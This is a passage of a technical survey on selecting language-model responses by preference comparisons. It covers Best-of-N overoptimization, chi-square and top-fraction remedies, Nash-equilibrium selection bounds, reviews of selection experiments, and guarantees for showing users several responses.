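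In terms of the chi-square divergence, the rate is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\,\chi^2(\pi_c, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. A reversed outcome has an error of 1, which equals its square, so apart from ties $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is a mean squared error and $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ plays the role of $\varepsilon$. This is the same square-root rate as before, with the error now coming from pairs.

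Too large an $N$ still causes overoptimization. Sriraman and Block fix this by returning a random response from the top-scoring $1/M$ of the sample, with $M$ held constant as $N$ grows. The term $N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ becomes $M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, so the bound no longer gets worse as $N$ increases.

The news summaries from the first section show how these rules behave. The model gives a vague summary 70% of the time, an accurate one 28% and a polished one with an invented detail 2%. Their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The last four rows hold for any very large sample.

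| Rule | Accurate | Polished | Average true value | Win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, $N = 6$ | 77% | 11% | 0.65 | 71% |
| Best-of-N, $N = 64$ | 27% | 73% | −0.45 | 24% |
| chi-square, $\beta = 0.32$ | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 75% |
| chi-square, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0% | 100% | −1 | 1% |
| random draw from the top quarter | 92% | 8% | 0.84 | 79% |
| random draw from the top 1/64 | 0% | 100% | −1 | 1% |

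Both remedies make extra samples harmless, but a developer who sets $\beta$ too low or $M$ too high still gets the polished summary every time. The good settings in the table were chosen with hindsight. The right value depends on the size of the error, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Neither remedy is best for every objective. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-square method's shortfall in win rate can be larger than the top-fraction rule's by any factor, even with the best $\beta$. They also remark that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned Best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-square method or needed fewer samples.

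### One wrong pair and one wrong score

Hosseini and colleagues set their rate of $\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$ beside the reward-based rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$. The two rates reflect how much error an average can hide. With $K = 100$ equally likely responses and an average error of 0.001 in each case:

| All of the error is on | Share of the average | Largest possible error |
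|---|---|---|
| one pair | 2 in $K^2$ | $\varepsilon K/\sqrt2 \approx 0.071$ |
| one score | 1 in $K$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt K = 0.010$ |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is a probability and the second is in units of reward. Near a tie, a reward difference of 0.010 changes the probability of winning by only 0.0025. The losses also differ, since a duality gap is twice an excess win rate and regret is an amount of reward.

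For a fairer comparison, let the comparator compute its preferences from scores and measure its error on pairs. If it misjudges the score of $y_2$, it misjudges $y_2$ against all $K - 1$ other responses, which is $2(K-1)$ ordered pairs instead of 2. If each of those preferences is off by $d$, then

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{2(K-1)\,d^2}{K^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{K/2}.$$

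At $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $d$ is 0.0071, a tenth of what can go undetected in one isolated pair. For $y_2$ to overtake $y_1$ in a ranking, its score has to rise, which also improves its results against the other 98 responses. The two-world argument weakens by the same factor of ten, and its lower bound on every method's gap falls from 0.035 to about 0.0035.

This doesn't apply to World B, because no score fits its preferences: $y_2$ beats $y_1$ and $y_1$ beats $y_3$, but $y_2$ only ties with $y_3$. The lower bound requires preferences that can change on one pair without changing on any other, but it doesn't require a majority cycle, since World B has none.

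### Close contests among good responses

The square root depends on a wrong score affecting many comparisons, which doesn't always happen. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have a reward lead of about 10 over the other 98 responses, so that each beats any of them 99.995% of the time. The comparator reports a tie between $y_1$ and $y_2$ when 57% of people actually prefer one of them, and its output doesn't indicate which one.

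A Bradley–Terry model fits both cases, so every preference here comes from a reward. The better leader's reward is higher by 0.28, which changes its win rate against the weak responses by only about 0.00001. Almost all the error is therefore on one pair again, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the error there can be as large as 0.071. By the same argument as before, any policy has a gap of at least 0.071 in one of the two cases, which is twice the gap that the original construction forces.

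So a lower bound proportional to $\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$ holds for Bradley–Terry preferences too. Hosseini and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from a small change to their construction. The bound doesn't contradict the reward-based theory, because the reward error for the same mistake is 0.02, not 0.001. A draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one of the two leaders 2% of the time, but two draws include both leaders only 0.02% of the time.

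If all rewards lie in a narrow range, the square root does hold. Let the comparator also follow a Bradley–Terry model, let $y_1$ have its highest score, and let the truly best response lead $y_1$ by a reward of $s$. Against any third response, the best one really does better than $y_1$ by at least $\kappa s$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range. The comparator reports that it does no better. It must therefore be wrong about one of the two comparisons for every third response, which gives $\varepsilon^2 \ge \kappa^2 s^2/2K$, and always returning $y_1$ has a gap of at most

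$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K}{\sqrt2\,\kappa}.$$

For rewards within a range of 1, the bound is $3.6\,\varepsilon\sqrt K$, or 0.036 at $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For a range of 10, the constant is about 15,600, which makes the bound useless.

The case of two leaders is probably more realistic. If most responses to a prompt are clearly worse than a few good ones, most pairs are easy to compare, and a comparator can have a low average error while doing no better than chance on the pairs that determine which response the user sees.

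### A fixed opponent brings back the square root

General preferences also lose the extra cost when the opponent is known in advance. Suppose the goal is only to beat $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as often as possible. Then each response has an ordinary score, its win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$s(y) = P^*(y \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \hat s(y) = \hat P(y \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A policy's win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of $s(y)$ over the responses it returns, even if the preferences are full of cycles. The score's error is no larger than the oracle error, because averaging over opponents can only reduce the mean squared error:

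$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(\hat s(y) - s(y))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y, y'}\big[(\hat P(y \succ y') - P^*(y \succ y'))^2\big] = \varepsilon^2.$$

The theory of Huang and colleagues then applies with $s$ as the true reward. Their chi-square method comes within order $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\,\varepsilon$ of the win rate of any comparison policy.

A developer has to estimate $\hat s$ by comparing each candidate with $m$ fresh draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which adds at most $1/(4m)$ to the mean squared error. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, using 100 draws per candidate would at most double that error. For 64 candidates, this takes 6,400 comparisons, about three times as many as Best-of-Nash requires.

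The two worlds from the lower bound pose no difficulty for this goal. With $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $y_1$ wins 53.6% of comparisons with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in world A and 53.4% in world B, more than any other response in either world. Only one in a hundred of these comparisons is against $y_2$, so getting that pair wrong doesn't change the best choice.

Opponents other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fill in the range between the two rates. If the opponent is a fixed policy $q$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error of the score by $\sqrt{C^q}\,\varepsilon$, and the shortfall becomes of order

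$$\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\, C^{q}}\;\varepsilon.$$

When $q$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its coverage is 1 and only one factor of $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}}$ remains. When $q$ can be any single response, its coverage can be as high as $C_{\text{uni}}$, which adds a second factor of $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}}$ and makes the rate linear. The second factor comes from guarding against the worst challenger when the comparator's errors may fall on isolated pairs.

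The easier goal has the drawback described earlier: the response that does best against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can still lose badly to another.

### Rare challengers

The lower bound does not show that the upper bound has to depend on the universal coverage, because a bound that used the coverage of the Nash policy would fit this example about equally well. Under a uniform reference policy, any policy that always returns a single response has coverage $K$. In world A, the only Nash policy always returns $y_1$, so its coverage is $K$. In world B, every Nash policy returns $y_2$ at least half the time, so its coverage is at least $K/4$.

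A different example shows that covering the Nash policy is not enough. Suppose the reference policy returns D and E half the time each, apart from a third response, F, which appears once in a billion draws. D and E tie. One of two things is true about F:

- everyone prefers F to D, but 75% of people prefer E to F
- everyone prefers F to E, but 75% of people prefer D to F

In the first case no response beats E, and in the second no response beats D, so each case has a Nash policy with a coverage of only 2. Comparisons drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never involve F, so a comparator that treats D and E alike has a tiny oracle error in both cases. A method that samples only D and E can do no better than returning each half the time. F then wins 62.5% of comparisons in either case, which gives a gap of 0.25. Even a method that could also return F would have a gap of at least 1/6 in one of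 the cases.

This can't happen when preferences come from a score. If D and E have equal scores, F beats both of them or neither, so a method can choose between D and E without any information about F. General preferences are therefore harder here, regardless of the units of error.

Researchers first established this for games learned from a fixed record of play. Cui and Du's counterexample uses two games that differ in one unseen pair, but their payoffs cannot occur in a preference game, where the two players are interchangeable. The same is true of the 3-by-3 games in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* extends the result to preference games by constructing two games that satisfy the constraint on preferences. In both, some Nash policy makes no response more than twice as probable as the reference policy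 does, but every algorithm has a gap of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many comparisons it sees.

Cui and Du showed that the data don't need to cover every pair either. With 100 responses, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are enough to confirm that none of them beats $y_1$. Zhong and colleagues build on this by measuring how much uncertainty the data leave about pairs in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. Their algorithm solves a separate game for each player, lowering that player's payoffs on pairs with little data. For payoffs that are linear in known features, the algorithm's gap is at most proportional to this uncertainty, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the game.

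For long texts, even this condition is too strong, because some challengers are single strings with probabilities near $10^{-18}$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a guarantee that requires only that, whatever policy the algorithm returns, some well-covered challenger does almost as well against it as the strongest challenger does. Suppose the strongest challenger is one particular wording of an answer, and all wordings of that answer together make up 1% of the reference policy's output. A challenger that samples those wordings in the same proportions as the reference policy has a coverage of only 100. If people care little about the wording, this challenger is nearly as strong as the best single string.

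That guarantee holds for a fine-tuning method that applies the chi-square penalty in every round, under the assumption that the class of preference models contains the true preferences. Best-of-Nash has no such penalty and can put all its weight on one sample. A developer could cap each sample's weight at $M/N$ in the linear program, as the top-fraction rule does when it selects by score. The result would be an equilibrium only among policies that obey the same cap, and Hosseini and colleagues do not analyse this variant.

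## What the experiments show

Hosseini and colleagues tested Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summarization), HelpSteer2 (general requests for help), and UltraFeedback (instruction following). They generated 64 responses to each prompt with LLaMA3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, and used LLaMA3-PM to compare the responses in pairs.

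Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the returned response against a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order, and had to pick the better one each time. A response won if both verdicts favoured it, and the comparison counted as a tie if the verdicts differed. The expected win rate is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

| Dataset | Unselected response | Borda selection | Nash Mirror Descent | Best-of-Nash |
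|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 48.8% |

Both algorithms do much better than an unselected response. The Borda column shows a control that uses the same comparator and sample size but returns the response with the highest Borda score. This control achieves 88–96% of Best-of-Nash's improvement, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing among 64 responses with a good comparator, and computing an equilibrium adds at most a little.

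### Sample size, step size and models

On TLDR, the expected win rate of Best-of-Nash rose steadily from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64, or about 1.8 percentage points per doubling. Hosseini and colleagues take this as confirmation that larger samples bring the policy closer to the equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because a larger sample helps any selection rule whose comparator is reasonably accurate. However, overoptimization had not set in by $N = 64$, at least as measured by this judge.

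Nash Mirror Descent scored about the same on TLDR for every tested value of $\beta$, the parameter that controls its step size. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to tune $\beta$.

Replacing LLaMA3-PM with PairRM, which is 20 times smaller, also made little difference on TLDR. A smaller comparator is useful because the comparisons take up most of the computation. This result doesn't test the theoretical prediction that the gap grows with oracle error, since nobody knows the oracle error of either comparator. PairRM may be about as accurate as LLaMA3-PM on short summaries.

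The choice of base model mattered more. With LLaMA3-PM as the comparator, Mistral-Instruct (7 billion parameters) scored highest, followed by LLaMA3-SFT. Gemma-SFT (2 billion) was well behind, so selection evidently didn't make up for weaker candidate responses.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared their methods with LLaMA3-DPO, a version of LLaMA3-SFT fine-tuned on preference pairs. On TLDR, Best-of-Nash with 64 samples came close to LLaMA3-DPO's score. They left out the other two datasets because LLaMA3-DPO had been trained on them. Since LLaMA3-DPO's preference training came from tasks other than TLDR, the result doesn't show that selection can replace preference training on the task itself.

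### How much 100 prompts can show

Each prompt contributes a score of 1 for a win, one half for a tie or 0 for a loss. If $W$ is the share of wins, $D$ the share of ties and $E = W + D/2$ the expected win rate, the standard error over $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W + D/4 - E^2}{n}}.$$

In an experiment with a smaller base model, described below, Best-of-Nash won 29% of comparisons and tied 43%, which gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Without ties, the standard error at a win rate near one half would be 5 points. The 95% confidence intervals for most scores in the table therefore extend roughly 7 to 10 points on each side.

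The gains of about 25 points on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are far too large to be due to chance. The 10.6-point gain on TLDR is less certain. It would be only 1.6 standard errors if the errors in the two scores were independent and there were no ties. Because both scores come from the same prompts, the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

The scores presumably average several selections per prompt. With one result from each of the 100 prompts, every score would be a multiple of half a percentage point, and some, such as 73.1%, are not. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling responses, but it doesn't make the 100 prompts more representative of the dataset.

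### Borda selection and the equilibrium

To explain why the Borda rule did so well, Hosseini and colleagues checked how often its choice was a Condorcet winner according to the comparator. This was true in 73.8% of samples. In those cases the exact equilibrium always returns the same response as the Borda rule.

The share of samples with a Condorcet winner may be somewhat higher, because a Condorcet winner doesn't always have the highest Borda score. Cycles among the leading responses therefore occurred in at most about a quarter of samples, ignoring exact ties. Some of these cycles may be errors in the comparator's estimates.

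Hosseini and colleagues argue that the agreement is a property of the data and doesn't show that computing the equilibrium is redundant. That is fair as far as it goes. If the two rules differ on only 26.2% of prompts, even a substantial advantage there would look small on average. On UltraFeedback, where Best-of-Nash leads by 3.1 points, its advantage on those prompts would be about 12 points. On the other two datasets it would be just under 4. (This assumes the 26.2% applies to each dataset.)

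But the experiment is too small to establish such an advantage. If the two rules return unrelated responses on 26.2% of prompts, and each score varies from prompt to prompt as in the calculation above, the standard error of their difference is about 2.7 points per dataset. The average lead across all three datasets is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The experiment would need about 1,100 prompts in total, instead of 300, for a lead of this size to reach two standard errors.

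A more efficient test would use only the prompts on which the two rules disagree and have the judge compare their responses directly. The reference answer adds noise without helping to distinguish the rules.

The metric may also understate the value of an equilibrium. As shown earlier, the Borda rule works well against a known opponent that resembles typical samples, whereas an equilibrium protects against the strongest challenger. The UltraFeedback references beat typical samples easily, since an unselected response scores only 23.9% against them. This may explain why Best-of-Nash has its largest lead on UltraFeedback, but three datasets with this much noise can't confirm it.

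Nash Mirror Descent scored 0.4 to 2.1 points lower than Best-of-Nash on all three datasets. Small differences like these are expected even when there is a Condorcet winner, because after a limited number of rounds the average policy still gives some weight to other responses.

### A reward model trained on the same data

Borda selection still uses pairwise comparisons. To compare Best-of-Nash with Best-of-N, Hosseini and colleagues trained two networks from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. One scored a single response under the Bradley–Terry model, and the other compared two responses. LLaMA3-SFT then generated 128 candidates for each held-out prompt, and the judge compared each selected response with the one human annotators had preferred.

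| Selection rule | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| random candidate | 47.0% |
| Best-of-N with the Bradley–Terry reward | 64.0% |
| Best-of-Nash with the pairwise comparator | 68.0% |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, because the two networks share their training data and starting point. The 4-point difference is still within sampling error. If this test also used 100 prompts, its standard error would be about 5 points unless the two methods' results were strongly correlated. It would take about 600 prompts for a 4-point difference to equal two standard errors.

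The comparison also changes two things at once. Best-of-Nash uses a different kind of network and computes an equilibrium from its output. Borda selection with the same pairwise network would separate the two effects, but the experiment doesn't include it.

The earlier table allows a rough guess. On HelpSteer2, with a different comparator and 64 samples, Best-of-Nash did 0.9 points better than Borda selection. If that carries over, the 21-point improvement over a random candidate breaks down as follows:

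- 17 points from selecting with a reward model
- about 3 points from comparing pairs instead of scoring single responses
- about 1 point from computing an equilibrium

The last two figures are smaller than their own standard errors, so only the first is well supported.

Even if the 3-point difference is real, it need not come from preferences that a score can't represent. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward would rank responses by their Borda scores, as Borda selection does. A difference between the two would then mostly reflect how well each network learned from limited data and which opponents the scores were averaged over. This fits the earlier result of Hanneke and colleagues, where a comparator was easier to learn than a reward even though a true reward existed.

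### Selection compared with fine-tuning

In another control, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on HelpSteer2 with Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' method for training towards a regularized Nash policy. They used preferences from LLaMA3-PM both for training and for selection at inference time.

| Method | Expected win rate | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 34.2% | 13.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
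| fine-tuned with Nash-MD | 41.5% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 55.0% |
| Best-of-Nash, $N = 64$ | 50.5% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 43.0% |
| Nash Mirror Descent, $N = 64$ | 52.0% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 38.0% |

Fine-tuning mainly turned losses into ties, while selection more than doubled the number of wins. Best-of-Nash leads the fine-tuned model by 9 points, or about 1.8 standard errors if the errors are independent.

The paper's text gives different figures for the fine-tuned model, an expected win rate of 40.5% with 59.0% ties. These imply 11% wins, so they probably come from a different run or an earlier version of the table. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking.

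The result is weak evidence of the best that fine-tuning can do, because training lasted one epoch and used one group of settings. Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model size and training budget.

Selection also uses far more computation per prompt than the fine-tuned model. It runs a comparator 13 times the size of the base model on every pair of responses, while the fine-tuned model generates one answer. If each response has 500 tokens, 2,016 comparisons take roughly 50,000 times as much arithmetic as generating one response. Fine-tuning needs comparisons only during training. A developer who serves many prompts might accept a lower score to save computation, or fine-tune first and then select among a few samples. The experiment doesn't cover that combination.

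The ties are a weakness in the evaluation. The judge had to name a winner each time, so a tie means that its answer changed when the two responses swapped places. This happened in 38–55% of comparisons. Counting these cases as ties prevents the order of the responses from favouring either method, but the judge still gave no stable verdict on them.

### What the win rate leaves untested

None of these experiments measures the duality gap, the quantity in the theorems. The win rate against the reference answers can give only a lower bound on this gap, because the reference answer is just one possible challenger. If the judge's verdicts match true preferences and a policy's expected win rate against the reference answers is $E$, the policy's average duality gap is at least $1 - 2E$.

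On UltraFeedback, this bound is 0.52 for an unselected response, 0.09 for Borda selection and 0.02 for Best-of-Nash. Both selection rules do clearly better against this challenger than an unselected response does, but another response might still beat Best-of-Nash by a wide margin. On TLDR and HelpSteer2, both selection rules win more than half the time, so the bound is negative and gives no information.

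A better test would have the judge compare each returned response with the other 63 samples. For a rule that returns one response per prompt, this takes 12,600 queries per dataset if the judge sees each pair in both orders, far fewer than the 201,600 comparisons that Best-of-Nash needs for 100 prompts. The test would show whether a policy that is unbeatable according to one comparator is still hard to beat according to another, but it would not find responses outside the sample that beat the policy.

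People did not judge the outputs in any of these tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had instructions not to let length, order or stylistic flourishes influence its choice, but the frequent ties show that such instructions don't remove a bias. If the judge and the comparator both overrate a certain kind of answer, selecting more such answers raises the expected win rate without making responses better for users. Human judgments on the prompts where Best-of-Nash and Borda selection disagree would test for this at a modest cost.

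### Comparators that reason

Other experiments test whether comparing pairs of responses, without computing an equilibrium, works better than scoring responses one at a time. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a large advantage for comparing pairs. Its reasoning model compared responses in a knockout tournament to select one of 32 candidates. The questions had known answers and covered general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

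| Selector | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward model, 27 billion parameters | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| reasoning comparator, 7 billion | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% | 66.8% |
| reasoning comparator, 32 billion | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% | 77.4% |

The reward model outputs a score immediately, whereas the comparators can work through the problem first. The comparators were also trained on different data from the reward model, and the larger comparator's data included pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics questions. The comparators' advantage could therefore come from reasoning or training rather than from comparing pairs.

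Another baseline, a comparator with the same data and starting models that names the better answer without reasoning, helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of seeing both answers side by side. On RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better, the 32-billion-parameter version of this baseline was right 90.4% of the time, the reasoning comparator 91.2% and the reward model 94.3%. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, the figures were 90.9%, 98.3% and 98.1%. Reasoning helped the comparator most on these questions, but seeing both answers side by side gave no general advantage over a good reward model. However, RewardBench doesn't test selection among many candidates, and the 32-candidate experiment did not include the baseline without reasoning.

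The difference was much smaller against a specialized scorer. Selecting one of eight solutions to each MATH problem, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores the steps of a solution reached 88.5% accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter comparator reached 90.0% with one verdict per match and 90.4% with the majority of eight verdicts. A perfect selector would have reached 91.7%. Comparing all pairs and computing Elo ratings added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to these knockout results, so the extra comparisons were hardly worth making here.

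### A grader that beats tournaments

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reached the opposite result. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 olympiad problems from 2025, and human experts scored all 464 from 0 to 7. Every automatic selector also used o3. The best one graded each proof separately, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median of five runs.

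With 16 candidates, the proofs the grader selected had an average human score of 4.14, close to the 4.62 of a perfect selector. The grader beat knockout and all-pairs selection at every sample size. Running it five times on each of 16 proofs takes 80 queries, fewer than the 120 for all-pairs selection but more than the 15 for one knockout.

Much of the success of separate scoring depended on a detailed standard. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, an o3 grader selected clearly worse proofs. Few developers have a marking scheme for summaries or open-ended requests, and people may disagree about what one should contain. Separate scoring is therefore likely to work best where an explicit standard exists, which is also where cyclic preferences are least relevant.

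The grading scale also mattered. Graders that could only mark a proof correct or incorrect did much worse, and the simplest of them selected proofs with an average score of 2.48. Such a grader can't distinguish between two proofs it has marked correct, even if one is complete and the other has a gap.

### Comparing by aspect

Guan and Du come closest to isolating the effect of pairwise comparison, because they used the same aspect verifiers in two methods. In the first, the verifiers approved or rejected each of eight solutions separately, and the solution with the most approvals won. In the second, the verifiers voted on pairs of solutions in the knockout tournament described earlier. Guan and Du also ran a tournament that replaced the aspects with five votes on which solution was better overall.

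The table gives results for solutions by GPT-5.2. HMMT is a mathematics tournament. The HLE questions are multiple-choice and come from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The chess tasks require a legal move or the best move, which a chess engine scores in units of one pawn.

| Method | HMMT | HLE | Legal move | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate approval, by aspect | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% | 1.86 |
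| pairs, general question | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 1.52 |
| pairs, by aspect | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 1.98 |

When both methods used the same aspects, comparing pairs did better than separate approval on all five tasks for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In seven of these ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The advantage was 8 points (interval 4.3 to 12.7) for legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, and 3.2 points (interval −1.1 to 8.6) for HMMT.

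But in nine of the ten cases, comparing pairs with a general question did worse than approving solutions separately by aspect. What the verifiers looked for therefore mattered at least as much as whether they saw one solution or two. Guan and Du did not test separate approval with a general question, so their experiments don't show how much each change contributes on its own.

Pairwise comparison may also do better partly because approval is coarse. Five verifiers can give a solution only six different totals, so ties among eight solutions are common, and the approval method breaks them at random. Comparison can separate two solutions that every verifier would approve. A finer scale can too, as the proof-grading experiment shows, so scoring each aspect from 0 to 7 would be a stronger competitor to pairwise comparison than approval is. It would probably also take less compute than the tournament,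 which can process up to about four times as much input text as separate approval.

Guan and Du also compared all 28 pairs of GPT-5.2's solutions to each of 300 problems about legal chess moves. Returning the solution with the most wins, a rule that involves no equilibrium, raised accuracy from 70.0% for the knockout to 75.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 80.0%. The extra comparisons recovered 17 of the 30 problems on which the knockout had missed an available correct answer, a much larger benefit than in the MATH experiment.

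Better selection could still improve accuracy much more on HLE than on HMMT. GPT-5.2 generated 16 solutions per HMMT problem. None were correct for 57% of problems, and the aspect tournament failed to select an available correct solution for only 1.1%. On HLE, the tournament failed to select an available correct answer for 12.7% of problems, so a perfect selector would have raised accuracy from 15.3% to 28%.

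## When the user sees several responses

The selection rules so far return one response. An assistant can instead show several and let the user pick. The responses in a set can satisfy different users, so a set can guarantee a win rate above one half, which a single response cannot.

Cai and Zheng define robust alignment for this setting. A method that shows $k$ responses achieves $(k, f)$-robust alignment if it wins at least a share $f$ of comparisons against every policy that returns a single response. The set wins when the user likes at least one of its responses at least as much as the opponent's. The best guarantee that holds for every population is

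$$f(k) = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

| Responses shown | Guaranteed win rate | Largest share of users who prefer the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

To reach 90% with nine responses, a method must at least sometimes show every response that more than 10% of users rank first. Otherwise, a challenger that always returns the omitted response would win more than 10% of the time.

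### Where the rate comes from

Suppose someone draws $k+1$ responses independently from one policy and gives the last one to an opponent. A user's favourite among the $k+1$ is equally likely to be any of them, so the opponent holds the strict favourite with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. The other $k$ draws therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

This holds for any policy, including $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without a comparator, nine unselected samples win at least 90% of comparisons with a tenth sample from the same policy. Guaranteeing the same rate is harder against a challenger chosen to beat the policy.

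The minimax theorem gives this guarantee if the method may use any distribution over sets of $k$ responses. If the opponent reveals its policy first, the method can copy that policy, draw from it $k$ times and win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time. By the theorem, some distribution over sets does equally well even when the method has to reveal that distribution first. Cai and Zheng adapt this argument from research on electing committees, including *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019).

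No method can do better in general. Take $m$ responses and a population in which all rankings of them are equally common. Since the method shows only $k$ responses, it shows some response with probability at most $k/m$. When that response is missing from the set, at least one user in $k+1$ prefers it to everything shown. The guarantee is then at most

$$\frac{k}{k+1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

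or 66.73% for two responses out of 1,000. This is a worst case, and higher win rates are possible when users agree more.

### Repeated draws from the Nash policy

If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy always returns A. Drawing more responses gives the user more copies of A, which doesn't help the 49% who prefer B.

If a policy returns A and B equally often and the user sees two draws, both draws are B a quarter of the time, and then the 51% would prefer A. The set therefore wins $1 - 0.51 \times 0.25 = 87.25\%$ of comparisons with A and $1 - 0.49 \times 0.25 = 87.75\%$ with B.

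| Policy | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| always A, any number of draws | 100% | 51% |
| A or B equally often, one draw | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| A or B equally often, two draws | 87.25% | 87.75% |

The scoring behind these figures favors the mixture, because it counts a full win whenever the set contains the challenger's own response. The preference game in earlier sections counts a response against its copy as half a win. If a copy counted as a full win in that two-player game, the equilibrium would return A 51% of the time instead of always.

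Mixing still has an advantage without this convention. If ties between identical responses are broken at random, two draws from the equal mixture win 66.2% of the time against A and 67.2% against B. With weights of 53% and 47%, both rates are exactly two thirds, while repeated draws from the Nash policy still win only 51% of the time against B.

The collapse would be common in practice, because most samples in the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues had a Condorcet winner. In those cases, a developer who asked Best-of-Nash for four responses would get the same one four times.

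### A game with $k+1$ players

To fix this, Cai and Zheng change the game so that its equilibrium accounts for the other draws. In their multi-player alignment game, each of $k+1$ players chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all $k$ others. Returning a popular response is less rewarding in this game because another player has probably returned it too.

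The game is symmetric, and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own policy. By a standard theorem, it has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy $\pi^*$. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. All $k+1$ responses are independent draws from $\pi^*$, and at most one can be a user's strict favourite. Each player's payoff is therefore at most $1/(k+1)$.
2. At equilibrium, no player can gain by switching. So no response $y$, even if a player always returns it, beats $k$ draws from $\pi^*$ with probability above $1/(k+1)$.
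3. The $k$ draws therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons with any $y$, and so with any mixture of responses.

*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that such a policy exists for populations of rankings. The proof uses a two-player game instead, and the paper names the policy a stable $k$-lottery, which is a maximal lottery when $k = 1$.

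$\pi^*$ has the advantage of being smaller than a general distribution over sets. For sets of four distinct responses out of 64, a general distribution has 635,376 probabilities, while $\pi^*$ has 64. An ordinary language model can also represent $\pi^*$, since the model only has to produce one response at a time.

With two responses, the equilibrium has a simple form. If a share $a$ of users prefers A, the policy returns A with probability $p$, where

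$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With an 80–20 split and four draws, $p$ is 58.6%. The set includes B 88% of the time and wins 97.6% of comparisons with either response. Always showing A would win only 80% of comparisons with B, but that meets the general guarantee for $k = 4$. So robust alignment alone does not require a method to serve a minority of $1/(k+1)$ or less, although the equilibrium does in this example.

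Whether the policy collapses onto A depends more on the payoff than on the number of players. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines each player's payoff as the average of its separate win rates against the others. Cai and Zheng point out that the ordinary Nash policy is already an equilibrium of that game, so it still collapses onto A.

### Choosing the number in advance

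A policy designed for $k$ draws may be a poor choice for fewer. Cai and Zheng prove that $\ell$ draws from it win at least $\min(k, \ell)/(k+1)$ of the time. For a policy designed for nine draws, this guarantee is 40% with four draws and 10% with one, while the Nash policy guarantees 50% with one.

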